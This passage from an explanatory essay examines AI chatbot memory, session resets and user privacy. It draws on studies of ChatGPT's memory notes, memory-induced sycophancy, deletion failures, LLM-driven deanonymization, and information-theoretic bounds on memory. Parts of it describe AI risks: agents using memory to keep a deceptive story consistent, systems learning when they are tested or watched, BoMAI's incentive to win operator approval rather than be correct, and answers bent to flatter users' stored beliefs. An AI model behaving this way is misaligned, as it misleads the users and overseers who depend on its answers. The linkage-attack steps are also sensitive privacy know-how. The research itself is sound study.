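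Psychological information appeared in 52 percent of notes, and the labels behind this figure are more reliable than those behind the other 52 percent figure, with 93 percent agreement. The category is less intimate than it sounds because it includes ordinary preferences and goals. Almost three quarters of the psychological notes recorded a desire of some kind, and 14 percent recorded an emotion. But some were very personal, such as a note that a user feared failure in major career decisions.

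ChatGPT's notes were mostly accurate. GPT-4o judged that 77 percent of them stated or paraphrased something the user had written and that 14 percent followed logically from it. It rated 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported, although some of the unsupported notes probably came from uploaded files that it could not access. One weakly supported note was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT wrote after someone asked for bands like Nirvana.

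Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied a much larger collection of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, which 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. An open model, Llama 3.3, detected personal health information in 21 percent of the conversations and in 41 percent of the 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 766 of these people. Again, ChatGPT had written over 95 percent of the notes without being asked.

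The 41 percent figure is probably too high. In 62 percent of the notes it counts, the health information was someone's age, gender or occupation, which Llama classified as background to a health question. Llama also scored every note for risk. It gave 82 percent of all the notes the lowest score, meaning that they contained no personal health data or only something general. The other 18 percent contained health information that it rated as at least somewhat risky.

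Zaman and Hoque's totals don't support their claim that memory disproportionately retains the riskiest disclosures. Llama rated 3.6 percent of the conversations and 3.6 percent of the notes as high or extreme risk. Symptoms made up 16 percent of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4 percent of those in notes.

Their examples support a different concern, that a note can turn a passing state into a lasting trait. When a user asked about a current illness, the system recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Other notes combined details, such as one recording that a user was 52, ran a family farm and attended a local program for severe depression. A neighbor could probably recognize the person from all three facts, even though many people are 52 and many run farms. Zaman and Hoque changed the identifying details before publishing.

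Both studies cover the older kind of memory. By September 2026 OpenAI had made the continually updated summary, produced by a background process it calls "dreaming", the default. Zaman and Hoque report that users no longer see individual entries by default and that the data export no longer seems to include them. If so, outsiders will find it harder to repeat either study on the current system.

### What accumulation adds

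A store allows a system to combine cues that are too weak to reveal much separately. Suppose a chatbot has worked out that a user belongs to the firm's Indian office, where 10 of the 40 engineers are new. The odds that this user is new are 1 to 3. In each session the user does something that new engineers do twice as often as experienced ones, such as asking which safety factor is normal. Each such cue doubles the odds:

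- after one session, 2 to 3, or a probability of 40 percent;
- after five sessions, 32 to 3, or a probability of 91 percent.

If the system were reset after every session, it would start from odds of 1 to 3 each time and never get past 40 percent. The calculation assumes that the five cues are independent. If the engineer asks about safety factors five times because the same supervisor keeps demanding one, the later questions add very little evidence.

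Memory also lets a system notice changes in a person. One late-night message from an engineer means little, but a chatbot that can compare this month's chats with last spring's might detect that the engineer has started working nights, or has stopped checking unit conversions since a deadline moved. What the system can detect depends on what it keeps. If it updates a summary by replacing "prefers to check every step" with "prefers quick answers", it loses the record of the change unless the old chats are still available.

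The most troublesome effect is that an early wrong guess can persist. In the earlier example, the engineer who asked about yield strength had a 77 percent chance of being new to the job. If the chatbot stores "User is a junior engineer", the note leaves out the 23 percent chance that this is wrong. In the next session, the chatbot treats the guess as a fact and explains basic points. An experienced engineer in a hurry may not object, leaving the note uncorrected.

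A wrong note could also lead to other wrong notes. Dash and colleagues found that on average 47 percent of the words in a note appeared in the message that triggered it. The share rose to 84 percent when they also counted the rest of the conversation and ChatGPT's earlier notes about the same user. They suggest that old notes may influence new ones. This is weak evidence, because adding any text increases the number of matching words. But such influence is plausible, since the old notes are in the context when the model writes new ones.

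### When remembered facts intrude

An accurate note can still do harm if it affects an answer that should not depend on it. *PersistBench* tests for two ways this happens. In *cross-domain leakage*, a fact from one part of the user's life appears in an answer about another, where it is irrelevant. In *memory-induced sycophancy*, the model changes an answer that should be objective to fit the user's stored beliefs or self-image.

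Suppose the chatbot has a note that an engineer distrusts bolts, and the engineer asks which type of joint lasts longest under vibration. A sycophantic answer would favor welding regardless of the evidence, and the engineer would probably approve it more readily than a correct one. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that a system's knowledge of its inspectors could spoil an inspection in this way.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 invented notes, each set followed by a question. The median model failed on 53 percent of the 200 leakage cases and 97.8 percent of the 200 sycophancy cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both, 4 percent for leakage and 59 percent for sycophancy. A Qwen model had the highest leakage rate, 91 percent.

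These rates don't estimate how often memory causes failures in ordinary chats. The researchers had one model generate notes and questions, kept variations that caused other models to fail, and had people check that the results were realistic. They ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was bad. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Comparisons within the experiment are more informative. When the researchers swapped in notes from unrelated cases, leakage became 2 to 12 times rarer, so the failures depended on what the notes contained, not just on their presence. Disabling memory also reduced sycophancy substantially.

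Keeping irrelevant notes out of the context helps, but it also removes useful ones. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each note was to the question and passed on only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60 percent reduced average leakage from 50 percent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 percent. But it also removed almost everything useful, so failures on questions that required a note rose from 20 to 97 percent. Having another model choose the relevant notes had smaller effects. Leakage fell from 50 to 31 percent and failures on questions that required a note rose from 19 to 27 percent, but sycophancy barely changed. This makes sense because a note about distrusting bolts is highly relevant to a question about bolts, so a relevance filter keeps it even when its influence on the answer is the problem.

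### Why deleting a fact can fail

A memory store often has the same fact in several forms: the original message, a note taken from it and a summary written from the notes. The user may see only one of these forms.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested what remains in a system's memory after deletion. They planted random codes in chat histories, in sentences like "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", and let a memory system store both the original text and a summary. They then deleted the codes in various ways and tried to get the model to reveal them by asking directly, asking what it remembered about the user, and posing as a developer.

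When the researchers deleted only the original text, the code could still be recovered from the summary in about 20 percent of cases, about the same as before the deletion. The rate was no higher because most summaries had left the code out. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers also rewrote the summary from the cleaned text, deleted it, or replaced the code in it with a redaction mark.

The deletion test used only 50 chat histories and two fairly small models, and its 20 percent rate may not carry over to real facts. A summarizer that looks for key personal facts should be more likely to keep "has diabetes" than a random code, so the rate for real facts could well be higher. Facts also survive in paraphrase. A search for "diabetes" will miss a summary that says the user avoids sugar and checks their blood every morning.

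The commercial products have the same difficulty. Deleting a chat in Claude leaves the memory entries that came from it. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT removes it from view at once and, with some exceptions, from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. But a separate saved note of a fact from the chat can remain, and deleting that note doesn't remove the fact from other chats, where ChatGPT may find it again. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to check the summary, the saved notes, current and archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

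Deleting a Gemini chat is supposed to stop Gemini from using it for personalization. If a fact in the chat also came from a connected app, Google tells the user to disconnect the app too, because Gemini could otherwise find the fact there. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it, but separates it from the user's account.

### The case for memory

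People use memory features because repeating themselves is tedious and because advice is often better when the adviser knows the background. If an engineer's last three brackets cracked at the same weld, a chatbot that remembers those failures can suggest that the weld is the problem, while a chatbot without memory would have no record of them when the engineer asks about a fourth bracket.

Memory could also help people supervise AI, as the computer scientist Chad DeChant argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated* (2025). DeChant uses "episodic memory", a psychology term for the memory of particular events, to mean an AI agent's record of what it has done. An agent needs such a record to give users a reliable account of its past actions, which can help them understand its behavior better and control it more effectively.

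Alongside these benefits, DeChant describes four risks. An agent that remembers what it has told people can deceive them more easily, because it can keep a false story consistent. It may retain information that people don't want it to have. Its behavior becomes harder to predict, because it depends on a history that nobody could test in advance. And it may gain *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested or who oversees it.

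To reduce these risks, DeChant proposes that users be able to read, add and delete an agent's memories, that the memories be detachable from the rest of the system, and that the agent be unable to edit them. Current chatbots meet some of these conditions. They store memories separately from the model's weights, and users can delete much of what is stored. But ChatGPT's summary may omit things the system remembers, and both ChatGPT and Claude routinely revise their own notes.

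The firm could get much of the benefit for supervision without giving the solver a memory. It could log every problem and answer for its safety staff to read, and never put the log back into the solver's context. The staff could then see that the solver had recommended the same weak weld three times. The solver could not use the log to build up a picture of the engineers, but the firm would hold a detailed record of their work, which carries privacy risks.

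## What does resetting between sessions remove, and what comes back?

Deleting one fact from a memory store can fail because copies of it survive in summaries and old chats. A reset avoids the search for copies by clearing everything at once, but people use the word for three different operations:

- A **reward cutoff** ends the period over which reward counts. Reward is the score that some AI systems learn to maximize. After the cutoff, nothing the system does can change its score for the finished episode.
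- A **memory wipe** empties the context and the memory store.
- A **weight restore** replaces the current weights with an earlier copy, which undoes any training since the date of the copy.

An operator can do any one of these without the other two. The solver's weights stay the same during use, so a memory wipe alone returns it to its starting state. If the developer instead trained the solver every night on that day's conversations, a memory wipe would not undo the changes to its weights. A weight restore would undo them but leave any stored notes, and the developer would still remember which versions had impressed the engineers.

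### A design that resets only the reward

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), a system with a reward cutoff and no other reset. They wanted to remove the danger that a capable enough reward-maximizing system could do best by taking control of whatever supplies its reward and of anyone who might interfere.

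BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps. BoMAI chooses its actions only to get reward in the current episode. A plan to gain power in the outside world can't increase that reward, because it could take effect only after the operator left, when the rewards are already final. Nobody can build BoMAI as described, since it would have to compare an unlimited number of models of the world, but the mathematics is precise enough to show what the cutoff at the end of the episode covers.

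At step j of an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, BoMAI tries to maximize

V = E[ r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1) | h ],

where E means the expected value, each r is a reward in the current episode, and h is the history of everything BoMAI has done, observed and received as reward. The sum of rewards stops at the end of the episode, but the history goes back to the start of the first one.

BoMAI learns from this history by assigning a probability to each of many *world-models*, programs that predict the next observation and reward. After every step, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities of the models that predicted well and lower those of the others. The design never resets these probabilities, so at the start of each episode BoMAI adopts the model that is most probable given all the earlier episodes.

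BoMAI observes only what the operator types, so a world-model that predicts well has to predict the operator. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model is among those BoMAI considers, BoMAI's predictions about an episode approach the true probabilities as it goes through more episodes.

For example, suppose two models start out equally probable. In one, the operator gives full reward to 80 percent of answers that contain a neat table, and in the other, to 50 percent. BoMAI gives one such answer in each of ten episodes, and the operator gives full reward to eight of them. The odds in favor of the 80 percent model are now (0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰, or about 6.9 to 1, which is a probability of 87 percent. The ten reward cutoffs do not affect this result.

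The design also favors world-models that need little memory during an episode. This discourages BoMAI from adopting a model in which its actions change the outside world in time to affect its reward. It doesn't discourage a detailed model of the operator, who is inside the room. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) extend the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* and state that an accurate model has to cover what happens in the room.

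BoMAI therefore has no reason to influence what the operator does after leaving, but it gets steadily better at predicting what the operator will approve. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can recognize correctness. They think people can safely fix this failure by trial and error. If a convincing answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in and ask for a new proposal, then ask in the next episode for the best argument against that proposal.

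This remedy works for mistakes that people notice. They will notice if a bracket cracks in the first week, but they might not notice for years that a safety margin is slightly too thin. Meanwhile, BoMAI's record of what operators approve keeps growing, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about inspections applies more strongly with every episode.

If BoMAI's history were wiped after each episode, it would never get better at its tasks, and its safety proof would no longer apply. The proof shows only that BoMAI very probably becomes unambitious *eventually*, once it has learned that nothing it causes outside the room can affect its reward. The learning that makes BoMAI safe also improves its model of the operator.

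### What a full wipe achieves

Now suppose that a system's weights are fixed and its operator clears both the context and the memory store after every episode. The next answer then depends only on the weights, the new input and the element of chance in how the model picks words. For a given set of weights,

P(answer | input, earlier sessions) = P(answer | input).

After a reset, if two engineers with very different histories send the same message, the model is as likely to give a particular answer to one as to the other, because it keeps no information about either of them from earlier sessions.

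If the solver wrongly guesses on Monday that an engineer is a beginner, the guess can't affect Tuesday's answer. Weak cues from separate sessions also can't add up, although they can in a chatbot with memory.

However, the input includes whatever the surrounding software puts there. If the software adds the engineer's name and job title from the staff directory at the start of each session, those details come back after every reset. Earlier sessions can also influence what the user types or attaches, so their effects return in the input.

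### What users bring back

People often return to unfinished work, and if the system has no memory, they have to supply the background again. The easiest way is to paste in the system's last answer, which may reflect what it inferred about them.

Suppose the solver explains why metal can crack below its yield strength in 90 percent of its answers to new engineers and 10 percent of its answers to experienced ones. An engineer in the Indian office, where 10 of the 40 engineers are new, pastes an answer with this explanation into a fresh episode. New engineers are nine times as likely to get the explanation, so its presence raises the probability that this engineer is new from 25 to 75 percent. The pasted answer brings back much of the solver's earlier inference. A wrong inference can return the same way, so an experienced engineer could keep getting beginners' explanations from a system that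 has no memory.

Files can hold even more information about people. A design document that an engineer has developed with the solver over six weeks may show which suggestions the engineer accepted, which ones a reviewer struck out and how the engineer replied.

Some users also write a description of themselves and reuse it. Chatbots make this easy with *custom instructions*, text that the software adds to every new chat. Stevens reports in *claude knows who you are* that Claude could identify the blog's author from these instructions alone, even after the author's location and some of the most revealing preferences were removed.

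People can also deliberately make a model carry information between otherwise independent interactions through its own outputs, as *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) showed.

Users have more control over ordinary pasted material than over a memory store, because they can read the material and leave things out before pasting it. The firm could ask its engineers to start each episode with a plain statement of the dimensions, loads and test results. This would take longer, and an engineer with a deadline will probably paste in the old answer instead.

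### What the operator keeps

A memory wipe clears what the model would otherwise receive, but the operator may still have a log of every session. If the log groups sessions by account name, it contains the accumulated information about each user that the wipe keeps from the model. The operator's staff, an intruder or a court could read it. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning that a lawsuit could require the company to produce users' most sensitive conversations.

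Other companies may have records too. Many websites contain *trackers*, code from outside firms that recognizes returning visitors, often with a cookie. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) explains that a tracker on a chatbot's website can link a visitor to a persistent identifier. If the site then sends the tracker information about a conversation, the tracker's owner can connect that conversation to the visitor. According to the paper, the first study to measure such tracking found that some chatbots shared information about conversations with at least one outside party.

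The information that reaches other companies doesn't have to be the full text of a conversation. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) searched the traffic from chatbot websites for prompts, replies, keywords, automatically generated chat titles and the web addresses of individual chats. It also searched for names, email addresses and cookies that could identify the user. A title that mentions a pregnancy test reveals a good deal even if the conversation stays private, and resetting the model doesn't delete a title that another company has already received.

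### Linking one session to another

The operator could try to make its log harmless by storing sessions without account names. Whether this works depends on **linkage**, working out that two sessions or profiles belong to the same person. People's interests and writing styles tend to stay the same, so two records can match even if neither contains a name.

Lermen and colleagues, whose agent identified scientists from interviews, also tested whether comments written at different times could be linked to the same person. They used public Reddit comments from people who had been active for at least three years and had written at least 200 comments. They tried to exclude bots, partly by leaving out anyone who averaged more than 24 comments a day. They then split each person's history at a chosen date and discarded the six months on either side, leaving a one-year gap with at least 100 comments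 before it and 100 after.

The comments from before the gap formed a *query* profile and those from after it a *candidate* profile. The task was to match 5,000 queries to 10,000 candidates. Half of the candidates belonged to the same 5,000 people, and the rest belonged to people who had no query. The attack had four steps:

1. Language models discarded comments that revealed nothing about the writer and condensed the rest into a list of distinctive, lasting traits, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
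2. Another model turned each list into an *embedding*, a series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers used these to find the 15 candidates closest to each query. The right person was among them about 80 percent of the time.
3. A language model read the 15 lists and picked the most likely match.
4. A smaller model compared the proposed matches with each other, two at a time, to rank them from most to least plausible.

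The ranking lets an attacker accept only the most plausible matches. *Precision* is the share of accepted matches that are right, and *recall* is the share of people with a true match whom the attack matches correctly. At 99 percent precision, the attack matched about a third of the users, with roughly 1,670 correct matches and 17 wrong ones. When it used only the lists of traits and the embeddings, the attack had about half the recall at this precision.

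Lermen and colleagues compared this with a classical method adapted from a 2008 attack on Netflix film ratings. The classical method used the Reddit communities each person had posted in and gave more weight to the rare ones. Its recall was close to zero even at 90 percent precision.

Reddit has far more than 10,000 users, so the researchers also estimated how well the attack would work with more candidates. They ran it with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates and found that recall fell by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase. If this trend continued, recall with a million candidates would be about 35 percent, at the looser standard of 90 percent precision. They call the estimate coarse and warn of large margins of error. They based it on three pool sizes, and a million is a hundred times the largest.

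Both profiles also came from the same account on the same site, so they were probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart. That similarity can't fully explain the result, because a similar attack matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with about 55 percent recall at 90 percent precision among some 89,000 candidates. But the people in that test had publicly linked their two accounts, so they may have been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous.

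The main Reddit test was also easier than many real cases because every query had a match. If some don't, precision becomes

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of queries that have a match. T and W are the rates of correct and wrong answers for those queries, and F is the rate at which the attack names someone for a query that has no match. Suppose T is 50 percent and W and F are both 2 percent. Precision is 96 percent if every query has a match but only 71 percent if one in ten does.

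Lermen and colleagues report that a simpler version of their attack, without the final ranking, would still have about 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision if only one query in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, this requires F to be at most about one in a million. They tested only about 5,000 queries that had no match, which is too few to establish a rate that low.

The solver's log would be an easier target in both respects, because there are only 200 candidates and nearly every session comes from one of them.

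### Linkage in real chatbot sessions

Messages to a chatbot differ from Reddit comments and are often fewer. Pham and colleagues tested linkage on real conversations because some people now reach chatbots through an *anonymizing proxy*, a service that passes on their messages without their name or network address. The AI company still sees the text and may be able to compare it with a user's old conversations if that user once had an ordinary account.

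The study used WildChat, a collection of general conversations with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and the earlier conversations as the company's history of named users. They had already removed usernames, file paths and web addresses from the programmers' messages.

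Comparing embeddings correctly matched at least one anonymous conversation for 50 to 75 percent of the programmers and up to about 10 percent of the WildChat users. Random guessing did so for less than 5 percent of the programmers and less than 1 percent of the WildChat users. The programmers' figure comes from only about 30 people. The test also allowed more errors than the Reddit experiment. Up to 10 percent of the users who did not appear in the named history had at least one conversation wrongly matched to someone who did.

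The firm's engineers probably resemble the programmers more than the WildChat users, since they return to the same projects and use the same technical terms. They have some protection as time passes, because matching was less successful when the gap between the named history and the anonymous conversations was longer. A larger history didn't always help the attacker, because it also added more people to choose from.

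Pham and colleagues tested two tools that rewrite messages to make users harder to identify. One put every message into a formal style, and the other replaced names and removed habits such as emoji and catchphrases. Neither substantially reduced the share of users the researchers could match. One reason is that a single recognizable conversation is enough to identify a user, so a defense has to work on all of that user's conversations.

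An operator can also link sessions without a named history by grouping those that seem to come from the same person. The researchers' methods scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher scores mean that groups mix fewer people together and keep more of each person's sessions in one group. The groups contained many errors but could still rebuild part of what the operator had removed by deleting the account names.

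### Why short sessions protect more than long ones

Two records are easier to link when they share details, and longer records have more chances to share them. Lermen and colleagues measured this with 9,781 Reddit users who had posted about films in 2024 in the main film community and at least one of five smaller ones. For each user, they made one set of film reviews from posts in the main community and another from posts in the smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets.

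| Films that a user discussed in both places | Number of users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

The overlap between two records can grow much faster than the records. Suppose an engineer has 50 recurring topics, and two records cover a and b of them, chosen at random. On average, the records share a × b / 50 topics. If each record grows from 5 topics to 20, a fourfold increase, the average overlap grows sixteenfold, from half a topic to eight.

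Short sessions therefore protect the engineers if the firm stores each one separately. The protection is lost if the log replaces an engineer's name with "User 117" but keeps that label on every session, because the sessions then form one long record.

The film experiment compared different people rather than shortening one person's record, so some of the difference may come from how frequent posters write. Linking two records requires details that appear in both, whereas a single remark can reveal someone's age. This may explain why record length seemed to matter in the film experiment, while Wang and colleagues found that the length of a mental health chat made little difference to how many attributes a model could guess at.

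Even a short record can be enough to identify someone if its details are precise. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the Netflix rating histories of 1,000 anonymous people and a small fragment of one person's history. The researchers changed about half of the ratings in the fragment by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. With just two films, GPT-5 identified the right history 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the classical method and 53.3 percent for Claude 4.5. With eight films, GPT-5 succeeded 99 percent of the time.

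These agents had a much easier task than matching Reddit users, because they had exact titles, ratings and approximate dates, and the right person was guaranteed to be among the 1,000. But a chatbot's log can be similarly precise. If it records the time of each session and the part number of each bracket, two short sessions could be enough to link an engineer to the firm's project records.

### Who can make the link

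Linking two sessions requires the text of both. A solver that starts with an empty context has only the current session, so it can't match that session to an earlier one by itself. Anyone who has the session logs can, including a model that is given them.

A model may identify people in the log even when the person who provides it isn't trying to. Ko and colleagues also tested agents on pairs of made-up datasets, one anonymous and one with names. In some tests they asked only for an ordinary analysis, but Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An instruction to protect privacy could suppress this, but the agents then did the analysis somewhat less well. If the firm asked the solver to search a year of logs for brackets that keep failing, the solver could link sessions to engineers within that one episode. Wiping its context afterward would not remove any names from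 its report.

People who have published a lot are an exception, because the model may have learned from their writing in training, and resetting a session doesn't change the model's weights. Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from her own unpublished writing, and it named her as the most likely author. She had used incognito mode with memory off. She got the same result through the developer interface, and so did a friend on another computer. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer.

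*Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify people from their writing without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples for comparison. It correctly named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them. It also identified the username behind 69 percent of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training.

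The solver is therefore very unlikely to recognize an engineer who has never published anything, but even right after a full wipe, a single message may be enough for it to recognize one who posts on a public forum every day. It could then use whatever its weights contain about that person's public writing, but it could not recover what the engineer told it in last week's session.

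## Can a limit on memory cap what is learned?

A memory limit lets the system keep a little information, so it is a compromise between a full reset and an ordinary memory store. To work out how much protection this gives, we can measure both the stored note and the facts about a person in bits.

### Measuring what a note reveals

A person learns more from an unlikely fact than from one they already expected. The usual measure of the information in a fact with probability p is −log₂ p bits. In examples from EFF, a digital-rights group, learning that someone is a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits if all twelve star signs are equally common, and learning that their birthday is January 2 gives 8.51 bits. Learning both gives 8.51 bits, not 12.09, because anyone who knows the birthday already knows the star sign.

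**Entropy** is the average of this measure over all the values a fact could have. It describes how uncertain someone is before they learn the fact. If a fact U has possible values u with probabilities p(u), its entropy is

H(U) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u).

A fact with 16 equally likely values has an entropy of 4 bits. In the firm's Indian office, where 10 of the 40 engineers are new, whether a given engineer is new has an entropy of 0.81 bits. This is less than one bit because "experienced" is already the better guess.

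**Mutual information** is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U; S) = H(U) − H(U | S),

where H(U | S) is the average uncertainty about U that remains for someone who knows S. Suppose the solver keeps a one-bit note of whether it gave an engineer the yield-strength explanation, which in the earlier example went to 90 percent of new engineers and 10 percent of experienced ones. For someone who reads the note, the uncertainty about whether the engineer is new falls from 0.81 bits to an average of 0.40. The note therefore carries 0.41 bits about that question, less than half of its capacity.

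### The basic bound

Let S be everything that passes from one episode to the next, and suppose it is at most M bits long. There are then at most 2^M possible states, so the entropy of S is at most M. Mutual information is the same in both directions, which gives

I(U; S) = H(S) − H(S | U) ≤ H(S) ≤ M.

This holds for any fact U about a person, however many episodes have passed. After ten thousand episodes, the system's memory is still in one of the same 2^M states, and once it is full, the system must discard something to add anything new.

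Even a very small store can accumulate evidence about one fact, though. The chatbot with memory in the earlier example combined weak cues from five sessions. A system needs only a running count of the cues to do this, and a count from 0 to 7 fits in three bits.

In the next episode the system has both S and a new input, X. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(U; S, X) = I(U; S) + I(U; X | S) ≤ M + I(U; X | S).

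The term I(U; X | S) is the information about U that the new input X adds to the stored state S. The memory limit doesn't restrict this term, so an engineer can type a life story into the message box and the solver will have all of it for that episode.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed separate controls for what a system retains and what it receives. Starting each task from the same saved copy of the system stops information from accumulating across tasks, which amounts to setting M to zero. "Knowledge metering" restricts the information a system gets while learning. Drexler warned that metering has to allow for what the system can infer as well as what people give it directly, and that with everyday knowledge of the world this can be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

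A stored note and a new input can together reveal something that neither reveals alone. Suppose one of 16 brackets has failed, and the solver's store holds only that bracket's number, which takes four bits. The next input is a list of which of 16 engineers approved each bracket. The solver needs both the number and the list to identify the engineer who approved the failed bracket. If U is that engineer, S the store and X the list, then I(U; S) is zero and I(U; X | S) is four bits.

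The memory limit still gives some protection in such cases, because the chain rule also works in the other order:

I(U; S, X) = I(U; X) + I(U; S | X) ≤ I(U; X) + M.

A system with M bits of memory can therefore have at most M bits more information about a person than a system without memory could get from the same input. In the bracket example, the list alone gives zero bits about who approved the failed bracket, and the four-bit note supplies all four.

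Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested whether AI systems reveal sensitive facts that can be inferred only by combining sessions. They wrote 288 fictional histories that implied such facts. For example, a user mentions the code for a program they have booked, and a directory entry in a later session shows that the code stands for counseling at a particular clinic. The researchers then gave a small Qwen model an ordinary task that didn't require the sensitive fact and told it not to volunteer private details.

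The model stated the complete sensitive fact in at least two of three attempts in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used. The rate was 22.9 percent when the model had the full history and zero when it had no history. Yang and colleagues did not limit the stores to a number of bits, so this did not test the bound. The results do show that a reviewer who checks notes one at a time could approve every note and still miss what they reveal in combination.

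### What the bound means for guessing

For the person concerned, the practical question is how much a note helps someone guess a fact about them. The best strategy is to guess the most likely value for each possible note. The probability that a particular value and a particular note occur together can't exceed the probability of the value alone. Adding up the best guesses over all 2^M notes gives

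P(correct guess with the note) ≤ 2^M × P(correct guess without it).

Suppose the firm has 16 equally large teams, and someone wants to guess which one an engineer belongs to. Without a note, the guess is right one time in 16. If M = 2, the note can record which of four groups of four teams the engineer's team is in, and the guess is then right one time in four. This is 2² = 4 times the original chance, and no two-bit note can do better.

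*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines the leakage of a signal as the largest such increase for any fact that someone might want to guess. The paper proves that the limit stays the same if the guesser chooses which fact to guess after seeing the note, or gets several tries. For example, two guesses at the engineer's team succeed 12.5 percent of the time without the note and at most 50 percent of the time with it.

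The limit applies to the average over all the notes the system might write, and a rare note can reveal much more. Low Entropy's blog post *Entropy and Privacy Analysis* gives the example of 100 people split into a group of 99 and a group of one. Revealing which group someone is in gives only 0.08 bits on average, but for the person in the group of one it gives 6.64 bits, which identifies them.

The guessing limit for a one-bit note still holds in this example, since the average chance of identifying a random member of the 100 rises only from 1 to 2 percent. A result in *Fuzzy Extractors*, a work on making secret keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, limits how often a very revealing note can occur. If the average chance of a correct guess is 2 percent, notes that raise the chance to 20 percent or more can occur at most a tenth of the time.

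A limit on mutual information alone would be weaker than a limit on the size of the note. Issa and colleagues repeat an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, applied here to an 80-bit password. One system reveals the whole password one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. A second system always reveals 11 bits of it. The mutual information is 10.2 bits for the first system and 11 for the second, so the first looks slightly safer even though it is more dangerous. An 11-bit limit on the size of the note would rule out the first system, because a whole password would not fit.

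*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) trains a chain of AI agents with a penalty on the estimated mutual information between each agent's output and private data. This discourages leaks but sets no hard limit, because training can still favor a leak that improves performance enough to outweigh the penalty.

### How few bits can do harm

There are about eight billion people, and log₂ of eight billion is 32.9, so 33 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Three words can hold that much if each is chosen from a list of 2,048, since each choice carries 11 bits.

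Ordinary language is less efficient, but an identifying note can still be short. EFF calculates that living in ZIP code 40203, in Louisville, Kentucky, gave 23.81 bits of identifying information in 2007, when 452 people lived there. Adding a birthday and gender brings the total to 33.32 bits, which is probably enough to identify the person. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* estimates that an American's ZIP code, sex and full date of birth give about 29.7 bits, when 29 would be enough to distinguish everyone in the US. It cites privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding, based on the 1990 census, that these three facts identify 87 percent of Americans.

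Eight bits, the size of one ordinary text character, are enough to distinguish any one of the firm's 200 engineers from the others. If the reader already knows which engineer a note is about, a single bit can reveal whether that engineer once asked how to hide an error, so no memory limit above zero can protect every fact of this kind.

The memory features in current chatbots need far more than eight bits. If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits, so a 500-token summary can carry up to 8,500 bits. That is more than 250 times the number needed to single out one person on Earth.

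A tight limit would also make the memory much less useful. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, show that the same kind of bound applies to any compact memory, including an AI agent's notes, and that a system must make errors if a task needs more information than its memory can hold. If an engineer last used one of 1,024 equally likely weld designs, the solver needs ten bits to remember which. With only four bits, it can be right at most 16 times in 1,024. This is harder when a system has to decide what to keep before it knows the next question, because it must divide the space among everything someone might ask.

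A limit on bits applies equally to information about brackets and information about people, so the firm might do better to restrict the form of the memory as well. Drexler's sketch of an AI engineering system includes a catalog of earlier designs. The catalog accepts only new designs that perform well and stores them in a compact standard form. A separate component talks to users and does none of the engineering. A solver built this way could look up a bracket that worked, without any record of who had asked for it. Some of an engineer's habits might still show in the designs, but a few fields for material and dimensions leave much less room for them than free text does.

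### A total cap and a cap per episode

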